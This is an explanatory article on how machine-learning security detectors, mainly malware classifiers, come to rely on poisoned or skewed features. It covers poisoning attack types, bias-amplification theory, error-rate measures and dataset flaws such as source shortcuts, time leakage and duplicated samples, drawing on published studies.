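# Poisoned and skewed features in machine-learning security systems

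## What do feature, poisoning and bias mean in a security model?

Security software sorts very large numbers of program files, emails, network connections and card payments into harmless and harmful. Machine-learning models now do much of this sorting, and they learn their rules from past examples instead of following rules written by engineers. A malware detector learns from files already known to be malicious or harmless, a spam filter from old emails, an intrusion detector from recorded network traffic, and a fraud detector from past payments.

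Most of these models base their decisions only on a list of measurements that software extracts from a file or email. Each measurement is a feature, such as how often a word occurs in an email or whether a program imports a certain library. If the training examples are a poor sample of what arrives later, the model can give weight to the wrong features. Criminals also write many of the examples, so they have some influence over which features the model gives weight to.

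### One file through a malware detector

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a public benchmark of 3.2 million files and trained models on it, documenting each early step of building a detector in *EMBER2024*. They collected files that had just appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans user-submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. If a small software firm releases a harmless new installer and someone uploads it there, it joins the same pool as anything a malware author uploads that day. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, identify this collection step as a natural way in for attackers, because security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, often get them from such platforms, and find the incoming files very hard to screen.

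The next step, feature extraction, turns the installer into a row of 2,568 numbers in the EMBER2024 format. They include its size, the frequency of each byte value, matches for 76 strings or text patterns, the entries in its headers, details of its digital signature, and 88 indicators of errors and warnings from parsing the file. An outsider can influence this step without breaking into any system, because whoever writes a file decides what it contains and so, within limits, what the numbers will be.

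The installer also needs a label. Joyce and colleagues made sure that antivirus products scanned every apparently harmless file again at least 30 days after its first upload. They labeled a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if five or more unrelated products did, and they discarded the rest. The delay matters because 6,315 files in the collection passed every product at first and were labeled malicious only later. Attackers do not run the antivirus engines, but they can exploit disagreements between the engines and learned detectors, as the attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) does.

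Training then fits a model to the labelled rows. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. Severi and colleagues argue that security companies are risk-averse and keep control of the training software, so outsiders influence this step mostly through the data.

The trained model gives each file a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a file counts as malware, usually so that very few harmless files cross it. That choice also depends on data, so an attacker can shift the threshold indirectly. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, fed disguised malware labelled "benign" to a detector. In their most damaging setting, the threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.79 and the share of malware caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0%.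 The model's ability to rank malware above harmless files, which does not depend on the threshold, hardly changed. This suggests that much of the damage came from the higher threshold. The experiment used only 12,500 files, and the attack failed when the disguised files were labelled correctly.

When the installer reaches a customer's computer, the detector computes the installer's features, compares its score with the threshold, and lets the program run or blocks it. A malware author can also attack at this stage by changing a malicious file until its score drops below the threshold.

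The detector then needs regular retraining, because software and malware change. Researchers call this change in the incoming data "drift". The classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained on one year of files still performed well over the following twelve weeks, but did worse on malware families absent from its training set. Companies automate collection and retraining because there is so much new malware. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of 560,000 new samples a day. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) uses a set-up in which a second model picks out the samples that differ most from the training data, people check them, and the samples then enter the next training set. An attacker may get a file into that training set by making it look unusual enough.

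### Evasion, poisoning and the problem space

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), the 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, first divides attacks by when they happen. An evasion attack changes an input when the model makes a decision, without changing the trained model. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training samples, which changes the resulting model. Poisoning can therefore have long-lasting effects on a model's behaviour, as *SAGE* (2026) notes.

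The attacker must work with real objects. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real files, emails or traffic the problem space, Z. Feature extraction is a mapping φ from Z to vectors of n numbers, so a file z has the feature vector x = φ(z).

In software, the mapping from files to feature vectors has no usable inverse. Two different files can produce the same vector, and many vectors match no file. For example, if one feature is the file's size and others count its bytes, no file can match a vector whose counts do not add up to the size. An attacker who has calculated an ideal vector must still find a file that comes close to it, and each edit tends to shift other features too, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. The file must also keep its function, look plausible to an analyst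 and survive any clean-up the defender applies. An attack shown only on vectors is therefore weaker evidence of danger than one shown on real files.

Vassilev and colleagues sort data poisoning by its goal:

- **General damage**, which they call availability poisoning, makes the model worse across the board until it is of little use. In an early example from 2008, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter that trained on it began to block real messages. Such attacks usually show up in routine performance figures.
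- **One chosen target**, or targeted poisoning, changes the decision on a small number of samples and leaves the rest alone. The target may be a piece of malware that the attacker wants let through. It may also be a harmless program that the attacker wants blocked, and poisoning of that kind is a defamation attack.
- **A backdoor** ties a pattern of feature values, the trigger, to a class. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. The attacker has to act twice, once on the training data and again on the input that is to benefit.

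The taxonomy also grades attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, often of the feature format but not the training data. Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. In clean-label poisoning, every injected sample carries its correct label, so the attack suits malware detection, where antivirus engines assign the labels. It is also harder to detect, because checking for wrong labels doesn't reveal the injected samples.

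"Feature poisoning" is not a settled term. The NIST glossary has entries for data poisoning and model poisoning (direct tampering with a model's parameters) but none for feature poisoning. Some authors use terms that name the part of the sample the attacker edits. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "input modification" for attacks that change the features but not the labels, while *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) uses "input manipulation" for attacks that may change both features and labels. Dolejš and colleagues use "feature-space poisoning" for edits made directly to vectors. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), a "poisoned feature" is the single traffic measurement that carries a backdoor.

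Other work focuses more on how poisoning affects the model. *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2018) considers an attacker who tampers with data so that the defender selects features that are easy to fake later. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) distinguishes "feature collision", where poisoned data contradict what the model learns from clean data about a useful feature, from "feature insertion", where the model learns a new, misleading feature.

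Here, feature poisoning means adding or altering training samples so that the model gives a feature a weight the attacker wants. Because the definition is based on the effect, it covers all three goals in the NIST taxonomy and both mislabelled and clean-label samples.

### Three meanings of bias

"Bias" is used even more loosely. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) analysed the abstracts of 6,520 papers and found that researchers often use the word in incompatible ways. In cybersecurity papers it meant either a distortion in the data or a parameter that engineers tune to improve detection. The parameter is an ordinary part of a neural network and is unrelated to skew, but three other meanings of "bias" are relevant to it.

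The first is unrepresentative data. Half the files in both the training and test sets of EMBER2024 are malicious, and its labelling rule excludes every file that only one to four antivirus products flagged. Both choices make sense for a benchmark, but they give the training data a far higher share of malware, and fewer doubtful files, than a model will have to classify on ordinary computers.

The second meaning is that the model predicts one class too often. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) measure this as B = E[h(x) − y], where h(x) is the prediction, y is the truth, both are 1 for malware and 0 for harmless files, and E is the average over all inputs. B is therefore the share of files flagged minus the share that are malicious. False alarms raise it and misses lower it. Leino and colleagues call a non-zero B "bias amplification". In *A Systematic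 Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) instead use the term to mean that a model makes certain predictions more often for some groups than the training data would suggest.

The third meaning is unequal error between groups, which may be groups of people, publishers or devices. An invented detector that has scanned 2,000 files shows how far it can part from the second:

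| Publisher | Malicious files | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 90 | 900 | 9 |
| Small | 200 | 180 | 800 | 40 |

The detector flags 319 files, and 300 are malicious, so B is 19/2,000, or just under 0.01. By that measure, the detector has almost no skew. Yet a harmless file from a small publisher is five times as likely to be blocked as one from a large publisher.

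### Error rates and gaps between groups

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags, here 49 of 1,700, or 2.9%. Its recall is the share of malicious files that it flags, here 270 of 300, or 90%. Its false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that it misses, here the remaining 10%. The base rate is the share of all incoming files that are malicious, here 300 of 2,000, or 15%.

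The share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of files that are malicious. The main detector that Joyce and colleagues trained reached a recall of 94.48% at a false-positive rate of 1%. On their test set, where half the files are malicious, about 99 of every 100 alarms are correct. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, the same detector would catch about 945 of the 1,000 malicious files in a million and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in eleven would be correct. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, about half the alarms would be false if recall stayed the same, and in practice a stricter threshold lowers recall.

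Two measures compare groups. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, write S for group membership, Y for the true class and Ŷ for the prediction. The statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap in how often the model predicts class 1, whatever the truth:

SPD = |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)|

In the table, the detector flags 99 of 1,000 files from large publishers and 220 of 1,000 from small ones, so the SPD is 0.121. The equalised odds difference (EOD) compares error rates instead. It takes the gap in recall and the gap in false-positive rate, and keeps the larger:

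EOD = max over y ∈ {0, 1} of |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0)|

Recall is 90% for both groups, a gap of zero. The false-positive rates are 1% and 5%, so the EOD is 0.04.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, but they can disagree. If the detector flagged only 8 of the 800 harmless files from small publishers, the EOD would drop to zero while the SPD stayed at 0.089, because small publishers in this example account for more of the malware. The EOD is usually more informative for a security model, whose groups often differ in base rate, but unlike the SPD, it requires trustworthy labels.

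### Feature attribution

Error rates can show that a model has a problem, but not which feature is causing it. A feature attribution divides a single model output among the input features. The most common method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which splits a joint payout among players according to what each one adds. Suppose a file has no digital signature and contains a suspicious string. The missing signature alone would raise its score by 1, the string alone by 2, and both together by 5. If the signature is counted first, it gets 1 and the string gets 4. If the string is counted first, it gets 2 and the signature gets 3. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so the signature gets 2 and the string gets 3, for a total of 5. In the malware detectors that Severi and colleagues studied, a positive value pushes a file towards "malware" and a negative one towards "harmless".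 Adding up a feature's values across a whole dataset gives its usual direction, and adding up their absolute values gives its overall importance. The values describe the model and don't show whether a feature has any real connection with malice. An auditor can use them to look for a feature with more weight than it deserves, and Severi and colleagues showed that an attacker can use them to choose which features to poison.

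## How does a model become more skewed than its training data?

A detector trained on files that are 95% harmless may call 98% of similar new files harmless. Leino and colleagues, whose measure B captures this gap, trace it to two causes. The first is features that separate the classes poorly. With such features, even the best possible classifier leans towards the more common class, and correcting the lean makes it less accurate. The second is gradient descent, a common training method that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its error. It can give too much weight to features that carry little information, but this skew is avoidable.

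Leino and colleagues label the more common class 1. From here on, harmless files are therefore labeled 1 and malware 0, the reverse of the earlier publisher example. A positive B means that the model classifies too many files as harmless.

### Poor features favour the commoner class

Their first result concerns an idealised problem. Within each class, every feature follows a bell curve and is independent of the other features, and each feature has the same spread in both classes. The classifier knows all these curves and the true class shares, and it makes as few errors as anyone could. Proposition 1 gives its skew:

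B = 1 − p* − (1 − p*) Φ(β + D/2) − p* Φ(β − D/2), with β = −(1/D) ln(p* / (1 − p*))

p* is the true share of class 1. D is the distance between the averages of the two classes across all features, measured in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance). Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. β is how far unequal class shares move the decision threshold from the midpoint between the classes, and it is zero when the classes are equally common.

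For a malware detector, Φ(β + D/2) is the share of malware it catches and Φ(β − D/2) is the share of harmless files it flags. The formula is therefore the true share of malware, 1 − p*, minus the share of all files that the detector flags.

Suppose 95% of files are harmless and D = 2. Then β = −½ ln 19, or about −1.47. The detector catches Φ(−0.47), about 32% of the malware, and flags Φ(−2.47), about 0.7% of the harmless files. It calls 97.8% of all files harmless, so B is 0.028. If the classes were equally common, the detector would catch 84% of the malware and flag 16% of the harmless files using the same features, and B would be zero.

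The detector misses so much because there are 19 harmless files for every malicious one. A file whose features are ten times as typical of malware as of harmless software is still more likely to be harmless, with odds of 19 to 10. Calling it harmless is the better bet. The table applies three thresholds to 10,000 such files, of which 500 are malicious:

| Threshold | Malware caught | False alarms | Total errors | Files called harmless |
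|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 159 | 64 | 405 | 97.8% |
| No skew (B = 0) | 259 | 241 | 482 | 95.0% |
| Midpoint between the classes | 421 | 1,507 | 1,586 | 80.7% |

Removing the skew catches 100 more malicious files but raises 177 more false alarms. The scores of the two classes overlap, and moving the threshold changes which files fall on each side without reducing the overlap. Better features would reduce it. With D = 3, the best classifier would catch 70% of the malware at about the same false-alarm rate as in the first row. The "fewest errors" criterion also counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so a company that fears one more than the other has good reason to choose another threshold.

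Massidda, Soi and Giacinto (2026) found this trade-off with real malware in *Don't Trust Us*. They trained Drebin, an established Android detector that scores an app by the permissions, components and function calls it contains, and tested it on 4,760 apps from the last quarter of 2025. At the standard threshold, its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 0.93 and its recall (the share of malicious apps it caught) was 0.66. With a lower threshold and some retuning, precision fell to 0.85 and recall rose to 0.84. The detector then missed about 330 malicious apps instead of 710, but raised about 315 false alarms instead of 100.

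They also tried using two thresholds and sending the apps in between to a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs an app and monitors its behaviour. This set aside 6.7% of the apps and improved both figures on the rest. But of 50 harmless apps that fell between the thresholds, the sandbox cleared only 11, even when a person operated them.

The idealised formula also shows that with a 75% majority and class averages only half a standard deviation apart, the best classifier assigns almost everything to the majority. Leino and colleagues checked the pattern on four public datasets that roughly fit their assumptions. B was 0.02 for a breast cancer dataset with well-separated classes (D = 1.81) and a 63% majority, and 0.12 for a drug consumption dataset with D = 0.86 and a 78% majority. The classifier for the drug consumption dataset was right 75.6% of the time, less often than a rule that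 always guesses the majority, so some of its skew was avoidable.

### Rare threats and limited data

B, Leino and colleagues' measure of skew, can look reassuringly low when the threat is rare, because it can never exceed the rare class's share of the data. In *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks to find vulnerable functions in C programs. One of their datasets, from the communications software Asterisk, has about 300 secure functions for every vulnerable one. One network, CodeBERT, classified 99.77% of the test functions correctly but found only four of the nine vulnerable ones. It flagged five of the roughly 2,600 test functions, so B was below 0.002.

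According to Guo and colleagues, the misses occur because training averages the error over all examples. Secure functions account for nearly all of that average, so it can be very low even when the network does badly on vulnerable code. None of the seven standard corrections they tried worked in every case. Repeating vulnerable examples until the classes were equal raised CodeBERT's recall on Asterisk from 44% to 67%, but it left the other network's recall at 44% and cut its precision from 100% to 44%. When they chose a new threshold using separate validation data, CodeBERT found no vulnerable functions in four of the nine datasets. Guo and colleagues attribute such failures to differences between the validation and test data.

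Limited data adds to the problem. Proposition 1 assumes that the classifier knows the true class averages, whereas a real one must estimate them. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, study similar bell-curve data when the number of features is comparable to the number of samples. A linear classifier can then separate the training samples perfectly, even though the classes overlap, by exploiting chance patterns in the sample. This pushes the scores of training samples away from the decision boundary, but not the scores of new samples.

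In one simulation with 10,000 samples, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15%, this affected more than half of the rare class's training scores. The rare class is affected more because its true scores lie closer to the boundary. As its share shrinks towards zero, its error rate on new samples approaches 100%, while the common class's approaches zero. Shifting the boundary can make the two rates equal, but Lyu and colleagues prove that this changes only the classifier's constant term, not its feature weights. If the signal is too weak for the degree of imbalance, no shift does better than guessing.

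### Many weak features that lean one way

When the classes are equally common, β is zero and the ideal classifier has no skew. Leino and colleagues found that logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, can still be skewed if gradient descent trains it on too little data.

Researchers demonstrated this effect using artificial data split equally between two classes. One strong feature pointed towards each class, while a varying number of weak features all pointed towards class 1. The class averages differed by the same amount on every feature, but the weak features were noisier. In one series of experiments, their variance was 10, compared with 1 for the strong features. The ideal weight is the difference in averages divided by the variance, so each weak feature should have had a tenth of a strong feature's weight.

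Models trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 samples gave the weak features more than their ideal weight. One excess weight makes little difference, but hundreds in the same direction add up, so random variation in the weak features causes the model to classify too many class 0 samples as class 1. Across 100 training runs per setting, the skew grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more training data, which brought the weights closer to their ideal values. The weak features also had to be noisy enough to cause skew, though training eventually reduced the weights of extremely noisy ones.

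The training procedure affects the skew more than the error measure it minimises. Leino and colleagues found nearly the same skew with several error measures whenever they used stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small portions of the data. Logistic regression trained with L-BFGS instead had a weaker skew that appeared in fewer settings. A support vector machine, another linear classifier, had little skew when trained with a specialised solver.

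A malware detector's features can include thousands of strings and imported functions, each only slightly more common in one class, so the conditions for this skew could plausibly occur in security. Attackers can also exploit features that few training samples support. But Leino and colleagues did not test tree models, and Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM for their malware detector, which builds decision trees instead of learning one weight per feature.

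### Removing the weak features

Both remedies start by measuring each feature's influence, which is how much the model's output changes, on average, when the feature changes slightly. In a linear model, this is the feature's weight. For a deep network, they treat the last layer as a linear model whose features are the outputs of the layers before it.

*Feature parity* removes the least influential of the features that lean towards the majority class until equal numbers lean each way, and adjusts the model's constant term to compensate. *Influence-directed experts* keeps only the features with the strongest influence in each direction and sets the other weights to zero. It searches possible cut-offs for the combination that gives the least skew without increasing error on the training data.

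Leino and colleagues compared these with ℓ1 regularisation, a standard method that penalises large weights and drives many of them to zero. They used two image datasets with deep networks, and eight others with logistic regression. None is a security dataset. All figures below are percentages:

| Dataset | Majority share | B before | B, parity | B, experts | B, ℓ1 | Accuracy before | Accuracy, experts |
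|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| CelebA | 50.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0.2 | not run | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| arcene | 56.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| colon | 64.5 | 23.1 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 35.5 | 58.5 | 58.7 |
| glioma | 69.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 12.2 | 17.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| micromass | 69.0 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| pc/mac | 50.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
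| prostate | 51.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 | 10.0 | 28.1 | 52.7 | 90.2 |
| smokers | 51.9 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 8.0 | 33.0 | 50.0 | 59.0 |
| synthetic | 50.0 | 24.1 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 5.7 | 74.9 | 74.8 |

The experts method did best on seven of the ten datasets. On the prostate data, it cut the skew from 47.3 to 10.0 points and raised accuracy from 52.7% to 90.2%. This is strong evidence that most of the skew there was avoidable. On the colon data, no remedy removed more than half a point of skew, and ℓ1 regularisation made it much worse. Parity made almost no difference except on the arcene, smokers and synthetic data.

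The experts method reduced the skew by only half a point on the synthetic dataset, even though Leino and colleagues built that dataset to have the problem they describe, with 1,000 weak features leaning one way. ℓ1 regularisation reduced the skew to 5.7, but accuracy fell to 71.4%.

The number of features leaning each way doesn't predict the skew well either. Among the real datasets, pc/mac was the most lopsided, with 60.6% of its features leaning towards the majority, yet its B was only 1.6. The figures for prostate and smokers were 44.4% and 50.4%, and both had a B above 47. The models for those two datasets were barely better than guessing at first, so discarding features may have helped them mainly by making the problem easier to learn.

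### Model size, confidence and the amount of data

Hall and colleagues studied image classifiers for amplification between groups, which B does not always detect. They randomly split the classes of an image collection into "positive" and "negative", then inverted some of the images to create two groups. A setting ε controlled how strongly group was linked to class. At ε = 0.3, for example, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones.

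The amplification measure compares each group's predicted class rates with its true ones. If 80% of inverted images are negative and the model classifies 85% of them as negative, with a matching shift in the other group, the amplification is 0.05. A value below zero means the model weakens the link between group and class. Models showed no amplification when group and class were unrelated, but they consistently strengthened a partial link.

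Hall and colleagues varied model capacity through the number of layers (from 8 to 110), the width of the layers, and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Amplification was lowest at intermediate capacity and rose on either side. They suggest that a small model relies on whatever is easiest to detect, here the inversion, while a large one can learn both the class and the group, and uses the group to become more confident. The penalty that gave the least amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy, so tuning for accuracy alone can leave avoidable skew.

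Confidence was a weaker guide to amplification. Hall and colleagues measured overconfidence as the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Amplification rose with overconfidence among larger models but fell with it among small ones. Class imbalance can also distort confidence. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, predicted probabilities became less reliable as one class grew rarer, even after the researchers moved the decision boundary to its best position.

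More training data reduced amplification only beyond a certain point. Models trained on very small samples also amplified little, probably because they memorised chance details of the sample and never learned the link between group and class. By contrast, the skew that Leino and colleagues described was worst with little data, so a small training set may reduce one kind of skew while increasing the other.

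Later work complicates the finding on model size. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) tested image generators on handwritten sixes and nines in unequal proportions. Deeper models exaggerated the imbalance, but adding parameters without adding depth made little difference. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derived formulas for a simplified linear model. In that paper, amplification occurs when the gap in error between two groups is larger under one shared model than under separate models for each group. This can happen even when the groups are the same size, and it can become severe when a model has many parameters and about as many features as training samples. The three studies measure different things, so they don't give one rule for how large a detector should be.

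### Training time

Hall and colleagues saw the strongest amplification early in training. Accuracy rose quickly on images whose group matched the usual class and much more slowly on the exceptions. Amplification then declined before rising slightly near the end.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of the delay. It splits the training error into a majority part and a minority part. When the minority is small, almost any step that reduces the total error also reduces the majority's part, so training first moves towards a solution that ignores the minority. A solution that serves both groups is nearby, but the slope towards it is very shallow, so the remaining progress is slow.

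In one experiment, researchers cut one of ten image classes to 1% of its original size. A mid-sized network then needed 292% more training to reach 90% accuracy on the rare class than to reach 90% overall. A network with about half a million parameters needed 450% more, and one with 42 million needed 145% more. XGBoost, a tree-building program similar to LightGBM, showed the same pattern in preliminary tests, which makes the result more relevant to malware detectors. However, these accuracies were measured on the training data, so a model that eventually fits its rare examples may only have memorised them.

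Longer training may not always reduce the skew, either. In Subramonian and colleagues' theory, a model with more parameters than training samples amplifies the skew more the longer it trains, while one with fewer parameters than samples generally shifts from amplifying the skew to dampening it. The best time to stop training would then depend on the model.

### Groups that are easy to recognise

Hall and colleagues suspected that early amplification occurred because inversion was easier to recognise than the content of the image. When they made the model predict inversion and used the content to define the group, the model instead weakened the link between class and group early in training. They also blended two pictures, one determining the class and the other the group. Amplification appeared once the group picture was more visible than the class picture, and grew as the group picture became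 clearer. This is their most direct evidence about cause, although all their experiments used images, two classes and two artificial groups.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found a related pattern in real data. They adapted pre-trained models to new tasks using training sets of equal size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its training set included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training set included none from that source. The group's share mattered more when the pre-trained model already represented the two groups differently. If the same holds for malware, adding files from a neglected publisher would help most when the model easily distinguishes that publisher's files from others.

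Labelling errors also do more harm when the model can easily recognise the affected group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a medical imaging experiment in which researchers relabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative. The easier the group was to recognise, the further the model's accuracy for that group fell. When the group was hard to recognise, the model mostly overcame the errors by learning from the other group's correct labels. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found that such errors can also affect the classification threshold. Its mammogram classifiers used a threshold that allowed 10% false positives overall, and each group's results depended on whether the validation labels used to set it were clean or biased.

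## Why do security models learn the wrong features?

Amplification starts from a skew already in the data, and much of that skew comes from how people collect samples. Suppose a researcher downloads harmless programs from one website and malware from another. Any trace of the website inside a file then predicts the label, although it has nothing to do with what the program does. A model can learn such a feature, called a shortcut, even when no attacker is involved.

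Shortcuts can inflate a benchmark score, because the test files usually come from the same collection as the training files and the shortcut works on both. They can also make a deployed model systematically wrong, for example by letting through any malware from a website it has learned to treat as harmless. Researchers can detect an inflated score with a better test on existing data. To show that a model makes wrong decisions, they have to watch it in use, or at least change the shortcut and see whether its decisions change.

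### A review of 30 papers

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers published over ten years at four leading security conferences, on subjects such as malware, network intrusion and online scams. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common faults. At least partly, 90% of the papers had sampling bias, meaning that their data did not represent what a system would meet in practice. In 73%, the researchers had to some degree used information that a real system would not have, such as data from the future.

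Arp and colleagues found clear shortcuts, which they call spurious correlations, in 20% of the papers they reviewed. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers often could not tell whether shortcuts were present when a paper included no attempt to explain its model's decisions. Every paper had at least three of the ten faults, and only 22% of the faults found were discussed in the papers themselves. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed more recent security research on large language models and found that only 15.7% of the likely faults had been discussed.

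Thirty hand-picked academic papers are weak evidence about commercial products, and a fault in a paper's method may not have changed its results. Arp and colleagues therefore also ran four case studies to measure the effects of such faults.

### Malware and harmless software from different sources

One case study used AndroZoo, a public collection of more than 11 million Android apps. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those that at least ten antivirus products flag come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who samples from the collection without checking origins will therefore get harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese stores.

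In experiments by Arp and colleagues, Drebin, the Android malware detector that Massidda and colleagues also used, partly learned to recognise the store an app came from. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google Play. Arp and colleagues made two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. The first also had 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, and the second had 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. Drebin caught 96.4% of the malware in the first dataset and 84.6% in the second. The detection rate of another detector, OPSEQS, fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. Drebin's accuracy hardly changed (99.4% and 98.0%) because most of the apps were harmless.

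This is good evidence that the score is inflated. Arp and colleagues compared results between the two datasets but did not report how a detector trained on the first would handle malware from Google Play. The detector's reliance on the store's address suggests that it would miss some of that malware.

Another case study gives more direct evidence that a shortcut can change decisions. The task was to identify which of 204 programmers had written a piece of code for a Google programming contest. Most contestants pasted their own template into every entry, including code that the entry never used. When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods dropped by 48%. Models retrained without that code had accuracy only 6% to 7% below the original level. The original models had relied heavily on the templates, even though the remaining code contained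 usable signs of personal style.

The third case study concerned a dataset of 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them labelled as vulnerable. Buffers (blocks of memory that a program reserves) of some sizes occurred almost only in safe code; 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in safe snippets. The neural network VulDeePecker gave high importance to the number tokens that often stood for buffer sizes, and to brackets and commas. A simple linear classifier that counted short runs of tokens found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 81.8% for the network at the same false-positive rate. Arp and colleagues concluded that the network was probably combining telltale tokens and making little use of the order of the code. They did not test it on software from elsewhere, so the result casts doubt on the benchmark score but does not show what the network would miss in practice.

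### Old malware and new software

Sources can also differ in age. If a researcher combines old malware with recent harmless apps, a model can separate them by features such as calls to functions that Android added after the malware appeared.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such errors inflate results. The study tested two established detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. MaMaDroid models patterns in an app's function calls. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

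| How the data were split | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. A random split lets the model train on apps newer than some of those in the test. It also tends to put members of every malware family in the training set, whereas in real use new families keep appearing. In the third row, the test malware was newer than the training malware, as it should be, but the harmless apps came from another period. That error alone doubled MaMaDroid's score compared with the realistic test.

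The gap between the first and last rows shows how far a random split inflated the scores. Both detectors made many errors in the last row, which also simulates deployment. Shortcuts may not have caused all of them, because drift also lowers accuracy. In the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), even retraining did not always keep performance steady.

Time errors can also change which detector looks best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the three detectors that Pendlebury and colleagues compared. It came last in their two-year test, while a neural network using Drebin's features came first with an average F1 of 0.64.

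### Unrealistic class ratios

MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues collected estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious, which ranged from about 6% to 19%, and settled on 10%. They call an unrealistic ratio of malicious to benign apps "spatial bias".

Precision rises with the share of malware in the test set, so a test set with more malware than occurs in practice inflates F1. Pendlebury and colleagues trained one version of MaMaDroid on a set with 90% malware and tested it on later apps. The same trained detector had an F1 of 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were, so the difference came entirely from the share of malware in the test set.

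The ratio of malware to benign software in the training set changes the detector itself. A detector trained on a higher share of malware catches more malware but also raises more false alarms, much as it would with a lower threshold. The ratio in the test set should match the ratio where the detector will be used. In some studies of desktop software downloads, for example, most of the downloads were malicious.

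### Copies in the training and test sets

Researchers usually remove duplicate files by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate have different hashes, so both stay in the dataset. If one ends up in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can classify the test copy by having memorized the training copy.

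*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines ten public benchmarks that turn programs into pictures, most by treating bytes as pixels. The usual task is to name the malware's family or type. In the benchmark MaleVis, 50.6% of the test pictures had an exact or near copy in the training set. Larson and Leach retrained a standard image classifier on seven of the benchmarks, with no copies shared between the training and test sets. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five and did not change significantly on the other two.

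Removing copies also shrinks the training set, which could itself have lowered accuracy. Larson and Leach therefore added copies of the remaining training pictures, but accuracy did not recover. This suggests that the earlier score was inflated because the model had already seen some of the test pictures.

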